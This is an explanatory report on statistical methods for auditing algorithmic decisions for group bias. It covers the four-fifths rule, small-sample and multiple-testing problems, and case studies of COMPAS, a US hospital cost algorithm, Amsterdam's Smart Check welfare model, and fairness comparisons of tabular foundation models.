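The EEOC qualified the 80% figure in both directions, though people often quote it alone. A gap that fails the 80% test may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a gap that passes may still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at data from a longer period or from the same procedure used elsewhere. Under the full rule, the lender's 50 applicants from group B would probably lead to a request for more data.

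The rule's legal future is uncertain. EEOC guidance, *Title VII and AI* (2023), had extended the rule's approach to automated hiring tools. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected that it would rescind its part of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The opinion does not have the force of law, though, and a law firm alert, Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), warns employers that they can still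 be liable for disparate impact.

### The trouble with fixed cut-offs

Many audits outside employment law also compare a single number with a fixed limit, without the EEOC's exceptions. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that this holds a group of 10 people to the same limit as a group of 10,000 and produces both false alarms and missed gaps.

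A small group can easily cause a false alarm. If the lender's model really selected 30% of both groups, the measured rate for 50 people from group B would still fall below four fifths of group A's rate in about 18% of audits. With 10,000 people in each group and selection rates of 0.30 and 0.27, the ratio is 0.90, so the model passes the four-fifths test. Yet the interval for that gap runs from about 0.02 to 0.04, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

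Ferrara and colleagues describe the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference in selection rates, but the EEOC's rule applies to their ratio. The lender's gap of 0.10 would pass the 0.2 limit but fails the EEOC's rule.

Some researchers multiply each gap by the group's share of the population, so that small groups trigger fewer alarms. The lender's gap then shrinks from 0.10 to 0.005. This makes the lender less likely to mistake noise for a real gap, but it would also hide severe mistreatment of a small group. When Ferrara and colleagues applied this measure to two standard datasets, no single cut-off separated the statistically significant gaps from the rest.

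A statistically significant gap can also be too small to matter. With a million people in each group, a difference of 0.2 percentage points would be statistically significant, but few people would object to it. An auditor can avoid both problems by reporting the whole confidence interval and comparing it with zero and with the largest tolerable gap.

### Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing

Ferrara and colleagues propose a procedure called Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing, which chooses the statistical method according to how much data there is. It compares one group with everyone else:

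1. Count the people in four cells: selected and refused inside the group, and selected and refused outside it.
2. If every cell has at least 30 people, use a Wald test.
3. Otherwise, use a Bayesian test.
4. Report the gap, its interval and whether zero lies outside the interval.

A Wald test divides the gap by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. This is equivalent to checking whether the interval above contains zero. For the lender, 0.10/0.058 is about 1.71, which gives a p-value of 0.09. If there were no true gap, we would measure a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. But the model selected only 10 people from group B, so step 3 applies.

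The Bayesian test starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible shares of people in the four cells, and updates it with the counts. The default is a flat prior, which amounts to adding one person to every cell. For the lender, the updated distribution of each group's selection rate is

$$r_A \sim \text{Beta}(301, 701), \qquad r_B \sim \text{Beta}(11, 41)$$

A computer draws many pairs of rates from these distributions, subtracts one rate from the other in each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. This interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.19. It still contains zero, and it sits slightly lower than the Wald interval because the extra people pull group B's rate towards one half.

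The two methods differ much more in tiny groups. The bootstrap, a common alternative, resamples the test data many times and recomputes the gap each time. Ferrara and colleagues fitted boosted trees to Adult, a dataset of US census records, to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. The intervals below are for a group's selection rate minus everyone else's.

| Group | People | Wald | Bootstrap | Bayesian, flat prior |
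|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.203 to 0.073 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.178 to −0.118 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.130 to −0.098 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

For the group of two, the Wald interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the group's rate is known exactly. This happens because the model selected neither girl, so the estimated rate and $p(1-p)$ are both zero. The bootstrap interval also has zero width, because resampling two refusals can only produce more refusals. With 210 people, the three methods nearly agree.

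The choice of 30 as the switching point matters little. On the Adult dataset, across all groups and 20 random splits, the procedure found 1,159 violations with the switch at 1 person, 1,118 at 5, and almost exactly 1,097 at every setting from 20 to 1,000.

Ferrara and colleagues describe the Bayesian intervals as calibrated for any sample size, but that seems to overstate how well the flat prior works. If a model selects 10% of people and happens to select the only member of a one-person group, the Bayesian interval for that group's selection rate runs from 0.16 to 0.99. This excludes 0.10, so the test would indicate that the group is favoured, although luck alone would produce this result 10% of the time. A prior based on the selection rates in the training data, which Ferrara and colleagues also tried, would make such false alarms less likely, but in very small groups the result depends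 heavily on the prior.

### Groups too small to test

Some groups are so small that no result could reveal a disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues call this the "no-power" zone and calculate the group size at which it ends. If a model rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members for the test to show a violation, even when the model rejects all of them.

That figure can be checked by hand if the overall rate is taken as exact. After $n$ rejections and no selections, the flat prior gives a probability of $0.9^{\,n+1}$ that the group's true selection rate is above 10%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, this probability must be below 0.025. It is 0.02503 with 34 people, just above the threshold, and 0.0225 with 35.

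The limit is much lower when rejection is less common. If the model rejects 30% of everyone, 6 rejections in a group of 10 are enough. At 40% it takes 8, and at 50% it takes 9.

Models that select few people, such as those for awarding scholarships or choosing interview candidates, are the hardest to audit for small groups. If a scholarship model rejected all 30 applicants from one group and 90% of everyone else, an audit would find no significant violation. Rejecting all 30 is the worst the model could do to that group, so the audit could not have detected any disadvantage. An auditor should list such groups as untested rather than passed. In the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls the smallest gap that a test can detect in a group of a given size the "resolution limit" of fairness.

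### Certifying and flagging with empirical likelihood

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, offer a different way to build the intervals. For any quantity $M$ measured on each person, such as whether the model selected them, they define a group's disparity as

$$\epsilon_G = E[M \mid G] - \theta$$

where $\theta$ is a target, such as the average for the whole population or for another group.

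To test a possible value of the disparity, the auditor gives each person in the data a weight, and asks how far the weights must move from equality before the weighted data have exactly that disparity. If a slight reweighting is enough, the value is plausible. In the lender's case, take group A's rate of 0.30 as the target and test whether group B's disparity could be zero. The weighted selection rate in group B must rise from 0.20 to 0.30, which requires counting each of the 10 selected people as 1.5 people and each of the 40 refused people as 0.875. The test statistic is

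$$-2\,(10 \ln 1.5 + 40 \ln 0.875) \approx 2.57$$

Tang and colleagues prove that in large samples this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution if the tested value is true. For one group at the 5% level, the limit is 3.84. The statistic for zero is below that, so zero remains plausible. The confidence interval consists of every value whose statistic is within the limit. This method doesn't require assuming a shape for the data or estimating a variance separately, and the interval can be lopsided where the data are.

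In simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 rows and 2 to 10 groups, the 95% regions contained the true disparities 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for a bootstrap method. A faster variant, which measures the change in weights by squared distance, took about two seconds for a computation that took the bootstrap 50 minutes, but its coverage fell to 91% with 10 groups and 2,000 rows. These simulations measured the squared errors of linear models, so they are only indirect evidence about gaps in yes-or-no decisions.

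Tang and colleagues use the method for two tasks, certification and flagging. In certification, they test all the groups together against the null hypothesis that every disparity is zero. In flagging, they test each group separately to find the ones whose disparity exceeds a tolerance, such as 0.01.

The certification rule is weak because it issues a certificate whenever the test fails to find a disparity. The lender would get one despite a measured gap of 0.10, and testing fewer people would make a certificate easier to get. A more demanding rule would certify a model only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. To pass with a tolerance of 0.05 and selection rates of 0.30, the lender would need to test nearly 480 people from group B, even if the measured gap were zero.

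Tang and colleagues compared the precision of COMPAS, a reoffending score, for African-American and Caucasian defendants who scored 5 or more out of 10. They reported higher precision for African-American defendants, with a 95% interval of 0.018 to 0.058 for the difference. But their method uses the estimated Caucasian rate as the target, and the interval looks too narrow to include the uncertainty in that estimate. With 2,174 people in total and precision of about 0.6, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is at least 0.04 either way, so an interval with the same midpoint, 0.038, would include zero. Tang and colleagues give a theorem that estimating the target makes no difference in large samples, but they did not test this in their main coverage simulations, where they fixed the target at zero.

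With a tolerance of 0.01, the procedure flagged African-American men under 25 because the score had higher precision for them than for Caucasian defendants. Higher precision means that a smaller share of their high scores were mistaken, so this gap does not show that the score treated them worse. An auditor has to decide in advance whether a higher or lower value of each measure counts as harm.

### Intersecting groups and many tests

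Auditors test combinations of race, age and gender because gaps between subgroups can cancel out when each attribute is tested alone. For example, if four equally sized groups are split by age and gender, and a model selects 40% of younger women and of older men but 20% of older women and of younger men, the selection rate is 30% for men, for women and for each age group.

The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined. The COMPAS data that Ferrara and colleagues used have six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes. Single categories, pairs and triples make 83 possible groups, many of them tiny. At the 5% level, 83 tests would give about four false alarms on average if no gaps existed. Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing adjusts for the size of each group but not for the number of tests.

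Benchmarks have the same problem. With 120 prediction tasks and three fairness measures, a benchmark runs 360 tests, and about 18 of them would be significant at the 5% level on average even if no gap existed. That average holds even if the tests are related, but the false positives may then cluster, because the three measures on each task come from the same predictions.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 360 tests, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.00014, which limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. But every interval becomes nearly twice as wide, and an 80% chance of detecting the same gap requires nearly three times as many people.

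Tang and colleagues instead use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which tolerates some false alarms as long as they make up a small share of the flagged groups. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times $0.05/m$, and flags that group and all those before it. Here is an example with five groups:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
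|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | no |

The auditor would flag four groups without a correction, one with Bonferroni, and three with Benjamini-Hochberg. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the expected share of flags that are false to 5% or less.

Tang and colleagues prove this guarantee only for groups that do not overlap. Their COMPAS audit included both men and men under 25, so the theorem does not cover it. A stricter version of the procedure, which also divides the 5% by $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$, works for overlapping groups, but with $m = 360$ tests it divides every limit by about 6.5.

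Corrections also depend on counting every test the auditor ran. An auditor who tries ten measures and reports only the most favourable has run ten tests. Ferrara and colleagues urge auditors to report every measure they try.

When base rates differ, the impossibility results mean that the gaps normally can't all be zero. With enough data, a test will reject the hypothesis that they are, so it is more useful to test whether each gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance.

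### When the group column is missing

All these tests need to know who belongs to each group. The EEOC's guidelines require employers to keep such records, but many lenders and hospitals have none, partly because some laws restrict collecting them. Auditors then often infer the group from names and addresses. A common method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the two:

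$$P(g \mid \text{surname}, \text{area}) \propto P(g \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{area} \mid g)$$

Census data supply both factors. The formula assumes that, within a group, surname is unrelated to where people live. It gives a probability for each group, and auditors often label each person with the most likely group.

Wrong labels mix the groups together. Let $q_A$ be the share of people labelled A who really belong to A, and $q_B$ the same for B. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the model's decisions within each true group, then

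$$\text{measured gap} = (q_A + q_B - 1) \times \text{true gap}$$

With $q_A = 0.95$ and $q_B = 0.70$, a true gap of 0.10 appears as 0.065. An auditor who knows the error rates can divide the measured gap by 0.65 to recover the true one, but must also divide the margin of error by 0.65, which widens the interval.

Address-based errors, though, usually do relate to the decisions, because neighbourhoods also differ in income. This can make the measured gap too large. Imagine a lender with 2,000 applicants from two neighbourhoods:

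| Neighbourhood | Group A | Group B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 200 | 400 |
| South | 200 | 800 | 200 |

If the model selects both groups at the same rate within each neighbourhood, the true selection rates are 0.36 for group A and 0.24 for group B, a gap of 0.12. An auditor who labels everyone in North as A and everyone in South as B measures a gap of 0.20. Both labels are right 80% of the time, so the formula above divides this gap by 0.6 and gives 0.33, which is even further from the true gap.

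Weighting works better here. The auditor counts each person in North as 0.8 of a member of group A and 0.2 of a member of group B, does the reverse in South, and gets exactly 0.12. But this method assumes that the model selects both groups at the same rate within each neighbourhood, which is part of what the audit is meant to test. If the model instead selected 360 people from group A and 40 from group B in North, and 80 and 120 in South, the neighbourhood totals would be the same and the weighted estimate would still be 0.12, but the true gap would be 0.28.

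Without such an assumption, the auditor can only calculate bounds on the gap. Between 200 and 400 of the people selected in North could belong to group A, and so could from none to all of the 200 selected in South. The gap could therefore be anything from −0.20 to 0.60, even before allowing for sampling error. Better proxies narrow the range. If each neighbourhood were 95% one group instead of 80%, the same totals would put the gap between 0.10 and 0.30, enough to show which group the model selects less often.

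Asking a random subset of applicants which group they belong to can be more informative than inferring everyone's group. With answers from 100 people in each group, the lender could estimate the gap of 0.12 to within about 0.13 either way, a much narrower range than the bounds from the 80% neighbourhoods. The lender could also use the answers to check whether the labelling errors are related to the decisions, if the people who reply resemble those who don't.

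## Audits of systems in use

A deployed model scores real people, and officials act on the scores. An auditor who can see the scores, the decisions and the later outcomes can measure gaps between groups in the population the model affects. Few systems get this kind of audit. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam never checked whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and that France's social security agency never audited its own model for bias. However, auditors have examined a Florida court score, a US hospital algorithm and an Amsterdam welfare model in detail.

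### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS, made by Northpointe, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how the news organisation obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request. ProPublica kept only the pretrial scores and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 matches, 3.75% were wrong.

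ProPublica counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. It treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive is someone who scored at least 5 and had no new arrest. Its counts give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or more | 59% | 35% |
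| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe replied that the score was unbiased because it sorted Black and white defendants correctly at about the same rate. In both groups, about six in ten people with a score of 5 or more reoffended, so the score meant much the same thing to a judge. ProPublica responded that the results look very different to defendants, especially those wrongly marked as future criminals.

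Both sides described the table correctly. When base rates differ between groups, precision, the false positive rate and the false negative rate generally cannot all be equal. If both groups had had the overall precision and false negative rate, their false positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 percentage points. ProPublica measured a gap of 21 points, with a 95% interval of 18 to 25, which chance does not plausibly explain. The interval for the precision gap runs from just below zero to 8 points.

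ProPublica also used a regression to compare defendants who matched on age, sex, number of earlier offences, level of charge and whether they later reoffended. Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to score 5 or more. That figure applies to the regression's reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no earlier offences and did not reoffend. His chance of such a score was about 18% if he was white and 26% if he was Black. The regression did not include the questionnaire answers that COMPAS uses, so it cannot show which answers produced the difference.

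The data also contained a mistake. ProPublica dropped people it had followed for less than two years unless they had already reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate only from people who did, so the mistake barely changed either. Precision depends on both groups, so the extra reoffenders inflated it. With the error rates held fixed, correcting the mistake would lower overall precision from 61% to about 52%.

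### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems use algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of these algorithms, which was widely used, at a large academic hospital. The study used scores, health records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

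The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of a patient's care about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care later cost \$5,147 on average for Black patients and \$4,995 for white patients. An auditor who checked calibration only against cost, the algorithm's own label, would have found little wrong.

The scores predicted health much less accurately. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than white patients with the same score. This was because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients, whose care cost \$1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons including transport, jobs, distrust and discrimination by doctors,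 but their data do not distinguish between them.

They estimated in two ways how the choice of patients would change. First, they simulated swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was predicting, which no model can know in advance, so the 46.5% is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of a better model's results.

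The second estimate is more realistic. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way and changed only the label. These are the results for the top 3% of patients under each model:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
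| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still prefer to predict cost.

Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9%.

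The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, a decision caseworkers had previously made. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so being flagged by mistake can be distressing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 columns, such as assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out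 gender, nationality, age and postcode.

The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not needing investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
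| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

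To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Cases that had needed investigation counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and for less otherwise. For cases that had not needed investigation, the city did the reverse. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion in the data, and the gap on the city's measure nearly disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were mistaken grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants. The city told reporters that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

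In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model's bias had reversed, and it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city stopped the pilot that November and went back to its caseworkers, despite the biases it had found in their decisions. *Researchworthiness*, the entry on Smart Check in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, still listed more equal treatment than the existing process as one of the model's advantages when it was last edited in September 2025.

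Nobody has fully explained why the gaps changed direction. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A low threshold could explain why the model flagged too many applicants, but not why the gaps reversed.

Lighthouse Reports gives no confidence interval for the 22% difference, which may be partly due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants. A 22% relative difference would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 16.5% of women and 13.5% of men, and the 95% confidence interval for that gap would include zero. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of all applicants, the same relative difference would be statistically significant.

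It is also unclear how well the pilot could compare the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center story says that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which ruled out a comparison.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The city's measure was more practical because investigators rechecked only flagged applications in the first test, which is enough to count the people wrongly flagged. A false positive rate also requires the number of unflagged applications that were in order. Lighthouse Reports' definition counts an unflagged application as in order if caseworkers agreed that there was no need to investigate, so a problem that both the model and the caseworkers missed would count as a correct decision.

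Lenders have a harder version of this problem because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. In the first loan example, the lender approved 50 people from group A, of whom 40 repaid, and refused 50. It approved 28 people from group B, of whom 21 repaid, and refused 72. If none of the refused people in a group would have repaid, that group's true positive rate is 1. If all of them would have repaid, the rate is 40/90 = 0.44 for group A and 21/93 = 0.23 for group B. The gap could therefore be anything from 0.77 in group A's favour to 0.56 in group B's favour.

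A lender can narrow this range by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If 20% of the sample from group A and 12.5% of the sample from group B repay, the lender can estimate that it refused 10 qualified people from group A and 9 from group B. The true positive rates are then 0.80 and 0.70. But the lender loses money on most of these loans, and it would need many more than 122 refused applicants for a precise estimate.

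A cheaper method is to assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with similar records. This method fails if a loan officer refused people for reasons not in the table, or if the lender approved nobody similar. An auditor can also fall back on selection rates, as Alcarva did.

Audits of risk scores used in courts lack some outcomes, because a defendant in jail has little chance to commit a new crime outside. In one analysis, ProPublica did not count people as at risk while they were in jail. This adjusts for the lost time, but it does not show what they would have done if released. If judges detained more people from one group because of their scores, the remaining data could misrepresent that group.

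The hospital study largely avoided the problem because the hospital kept health records for patients whether or not they joined the programme. A diagnosis still requires a visit to a doctor, so counts of illnesses may be too low for patients with poor access to care. The blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern as the diagnoses, but these too exist only for patients who were tested.

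### Other thresholds and the causes of gaps

Missing outcomes also limit what an auditor can say about a different threshold. If a lender raises its threshold, it already has repayment records for the people it would still approve, but if it lowers the threshold, it has no such records for the additional people it would approve. Similarly, an auditor of Smart Check could use the recorded scores to estimate the effect of flagging fewer people, but not the effect of flagging more.

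A new threshold can change a gap considerably. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a mistaken high-risk rating, instead of about twice as likely. But the outcomes in that calculation come from a period when judges saw the existing categories, and judges might have released different people if they had treated a score of 7 as low risk.

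An auditor's ability to explain a gap depends on access to the system. Obermeyer and colleagues knew which label the algorithm predicted and had its inputs, so they could change the label and measure the effect. ProPublica had the scores but not the formula. Amsterdam gave reporters several versions of its model, but they could not explain why its errors changed direction between the first test and the pilot, partly because the applicants, the weights and the consequences of a flag had also changed.

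None of these systems was a tabular foundation model. To audit one, an auditor would also need the context rows used for each decision. If a lender kept only the scores, nobody could later rerun a disputed prediction or tell whether a change in the gap between groups came from new applicants or new context rows.

### Rules that require or obstruct audits

Since July 2023, New York City has prohibited employers from using AI to screen candidates unless the tool has had a bias audit. The city's rules, adopted that year, require auditors to compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but set no minimum ratio between groups' rates. This comparison cannot show whether a tool rejects a larger share of good candidates in one group than in another.

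US federal pressure to run such audits has weakened since the Justice Department's opinion against disparate-impact liability, although employers can still be liable. The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the 1978 hiring guidelines. That could leave auditors with less data, because the guidelines require employers to keep records by group.

In the European Union, data protection law can stop an organisation from using the column it needs for an audit. It generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not age or gender. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act originally made an exception. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) examines this exception as a response to the conflict between data protection and testing for discrimination.

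*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. The new provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, lets providers of high-risk systems "exceptionally" process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The first condition listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient. The National Law Review reported that in January, before lawmakers agreed on the text, the EU's data protection authorities had urged them to keep the strict-necessity requirement.

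According to Digital Policy Alert, the amendment also extends the permission to deployers, the organisations that use a system. This could matter a great deal for tabular foundation models because the developer may never see a bank's context rows, in which case only the bank can test the combination of model and rows that produces its scores.

The same regulation delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and at 12 months for certain regulated products. The new deadlines fall in 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). In December 2026, the Act's high-risk rules do not yet require a bank to look for bias, although the Act allows it to use ethnicity data to do so under these conditions.

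Article 4a's permission covers providers and deployers, so outside auditors still need another means of access. In Amsterdam, data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how reporters instead sent their tests to the city, where officials ran them and returned only totals. The reporters received counts for eight demographic splits, on three datasets, before and after the reweighting. They had to trust that the totals were genuine, and the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. A provider may also give an auditor different answers from those it gives ordinary users. Researchers including Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, are studying audit designs that hide the auditor's queries.

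## Comparisons of models on public datasets

Researchers using public datasets avoid the main obstacles to auditing a deployed system. Every row has a recorded outcome, so they can calculate all the error rates, and they can run as many models as they like on the same people. Most of the published evidence on group gaps in tabular foundation models comes from such tests. The researchers give an off-the-shelf model labelled rows as context and compare its gaps with those of conventional models fitted to the same rows.

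### The 132-task comparison

Kenfack and colleagues published the broadest of these comparisons in August 2026. They built 120 tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey (ACS), a US census survey. The models had to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, has public health insurance, lives at the same address as a year earlier, has a job, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. The researchers repeated these five predictions in eight states and measured gaps by gender, age and race separately. Each table held between about 3,500 and 12,000 people, a random fifth of whom formed the test set. Another 12 tasks came from six other datasets, on subjects such as credit, reoffending and hospital readmission.

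The table gives averages over each set of tasks. XGBoost is a boosted-tree method, a random forest averages the predictions of many independently grown trees, and k-nearest neighbours predicts from the most similar labelled rows. FairPFN is a foundation model that its developers pretrained to meet a causal definition of fairness.

| Model | ACS: accuracy | ACS: demographic parity difference | ACS: equalized odds difference | Others: accuracy | Others: demographic parity difference | Others: equalized odds difference |
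|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 0.771 | 0.120 | 0.140 | 0.796 | 0.101 | 0.097 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 0.770 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.793 | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| Random forest | 0.745 | 0.113 | 0.147 | 0.786 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| XGBoost | 0.744 | 0.116 | 0.144 | 0.780 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.107 | 0.134 | 0.784 | 0.099 | 0.115 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.716 | 0.106 | 0.139 | 0.732 | 0.065 | 0.078 |
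| FairPFN | 0.690 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.737 | 0.045 | 0.062 |

TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5 were the most accurate models on both sets of tasks. On the ACS tasks they also had the largest demographic parity differences, and Kenfack and colleagues conclude that the models' accuracy seems to come with a substantial loss of fairness.

The results support a weaker conclusion, that the two foundation models were among the least fair but most of the conventional models were about as unfair. On the ACS tasks, the foundation models' demographic parity difference was only 0.004 to 0.015 larger than that of the conventional models, or 4 to 15 people in every 1,000. Random forest had a larger equalized odds difference than either foundation model. On the other 12 tasks, TabPFN-2.5 had a smaller demographic parity difference than XGBoost, logistic regression or random forest.

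Kenfack and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences between models. The averages use absolute gaps, so chance inflates every figure in the table. The test sets of the smallest datasets have about 700 people. With 350 people in each group and selection rates near 0.4, the standard error of one gap is about 0.037, and a model with no true gap would still show an average absolute gap of about 0.03.

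The foundation models did not receive the sensitive feature of the query row, so any gaps not due to chance must come from proxies for it. A lender that leaves the gender column in its table might get different gaps with the same models.

The conventional models ran with default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the difference in accuracy. TabPFN-2.5 is also no longer the current version.

### How accuracy affects each gap

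A more accurate model can have a larger demographic parity difference without treating either group worse. The earlier formula for selection rates implies that when groups have different base rates but equal error rates, the difference grows as the model gets better at separating qualified from unqualified people. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.30, a model that selects 60% of qualified people and 55% of unqualified people in each group has a demographic parity difference of 0.01. A model that selects 80% and 20% has a difference of 0.12. A perfect model has a difference of 0.20, although it makes no errors in either group.

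A small study shows this pattern. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, compared TabPFN with conventional models on four datasets. These are some of their results for the first of two sensitive features in Heart, a dataset about heart disease:

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
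| TabPFN | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| TabPFN, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

Logistic regression looks fairest on demographic parity and least fair on equalized odds. The accuracy figures are doubtful. The paper lists 303 patients in the Heart dataset but describes drawing subsets of 500 rows from each dataset, so the file may have contained repeated rows. If the same patient appeared in both the labelled and test rows, a model could score well by matching the copies.

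On the Bank dataset, TabPFN and logistic regression both had a demographic parity difference of 0.10 for one sensitive feature, but their equalized odds differences were 0.09 and 0.58, respectively. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would have missed this large difference between the models.

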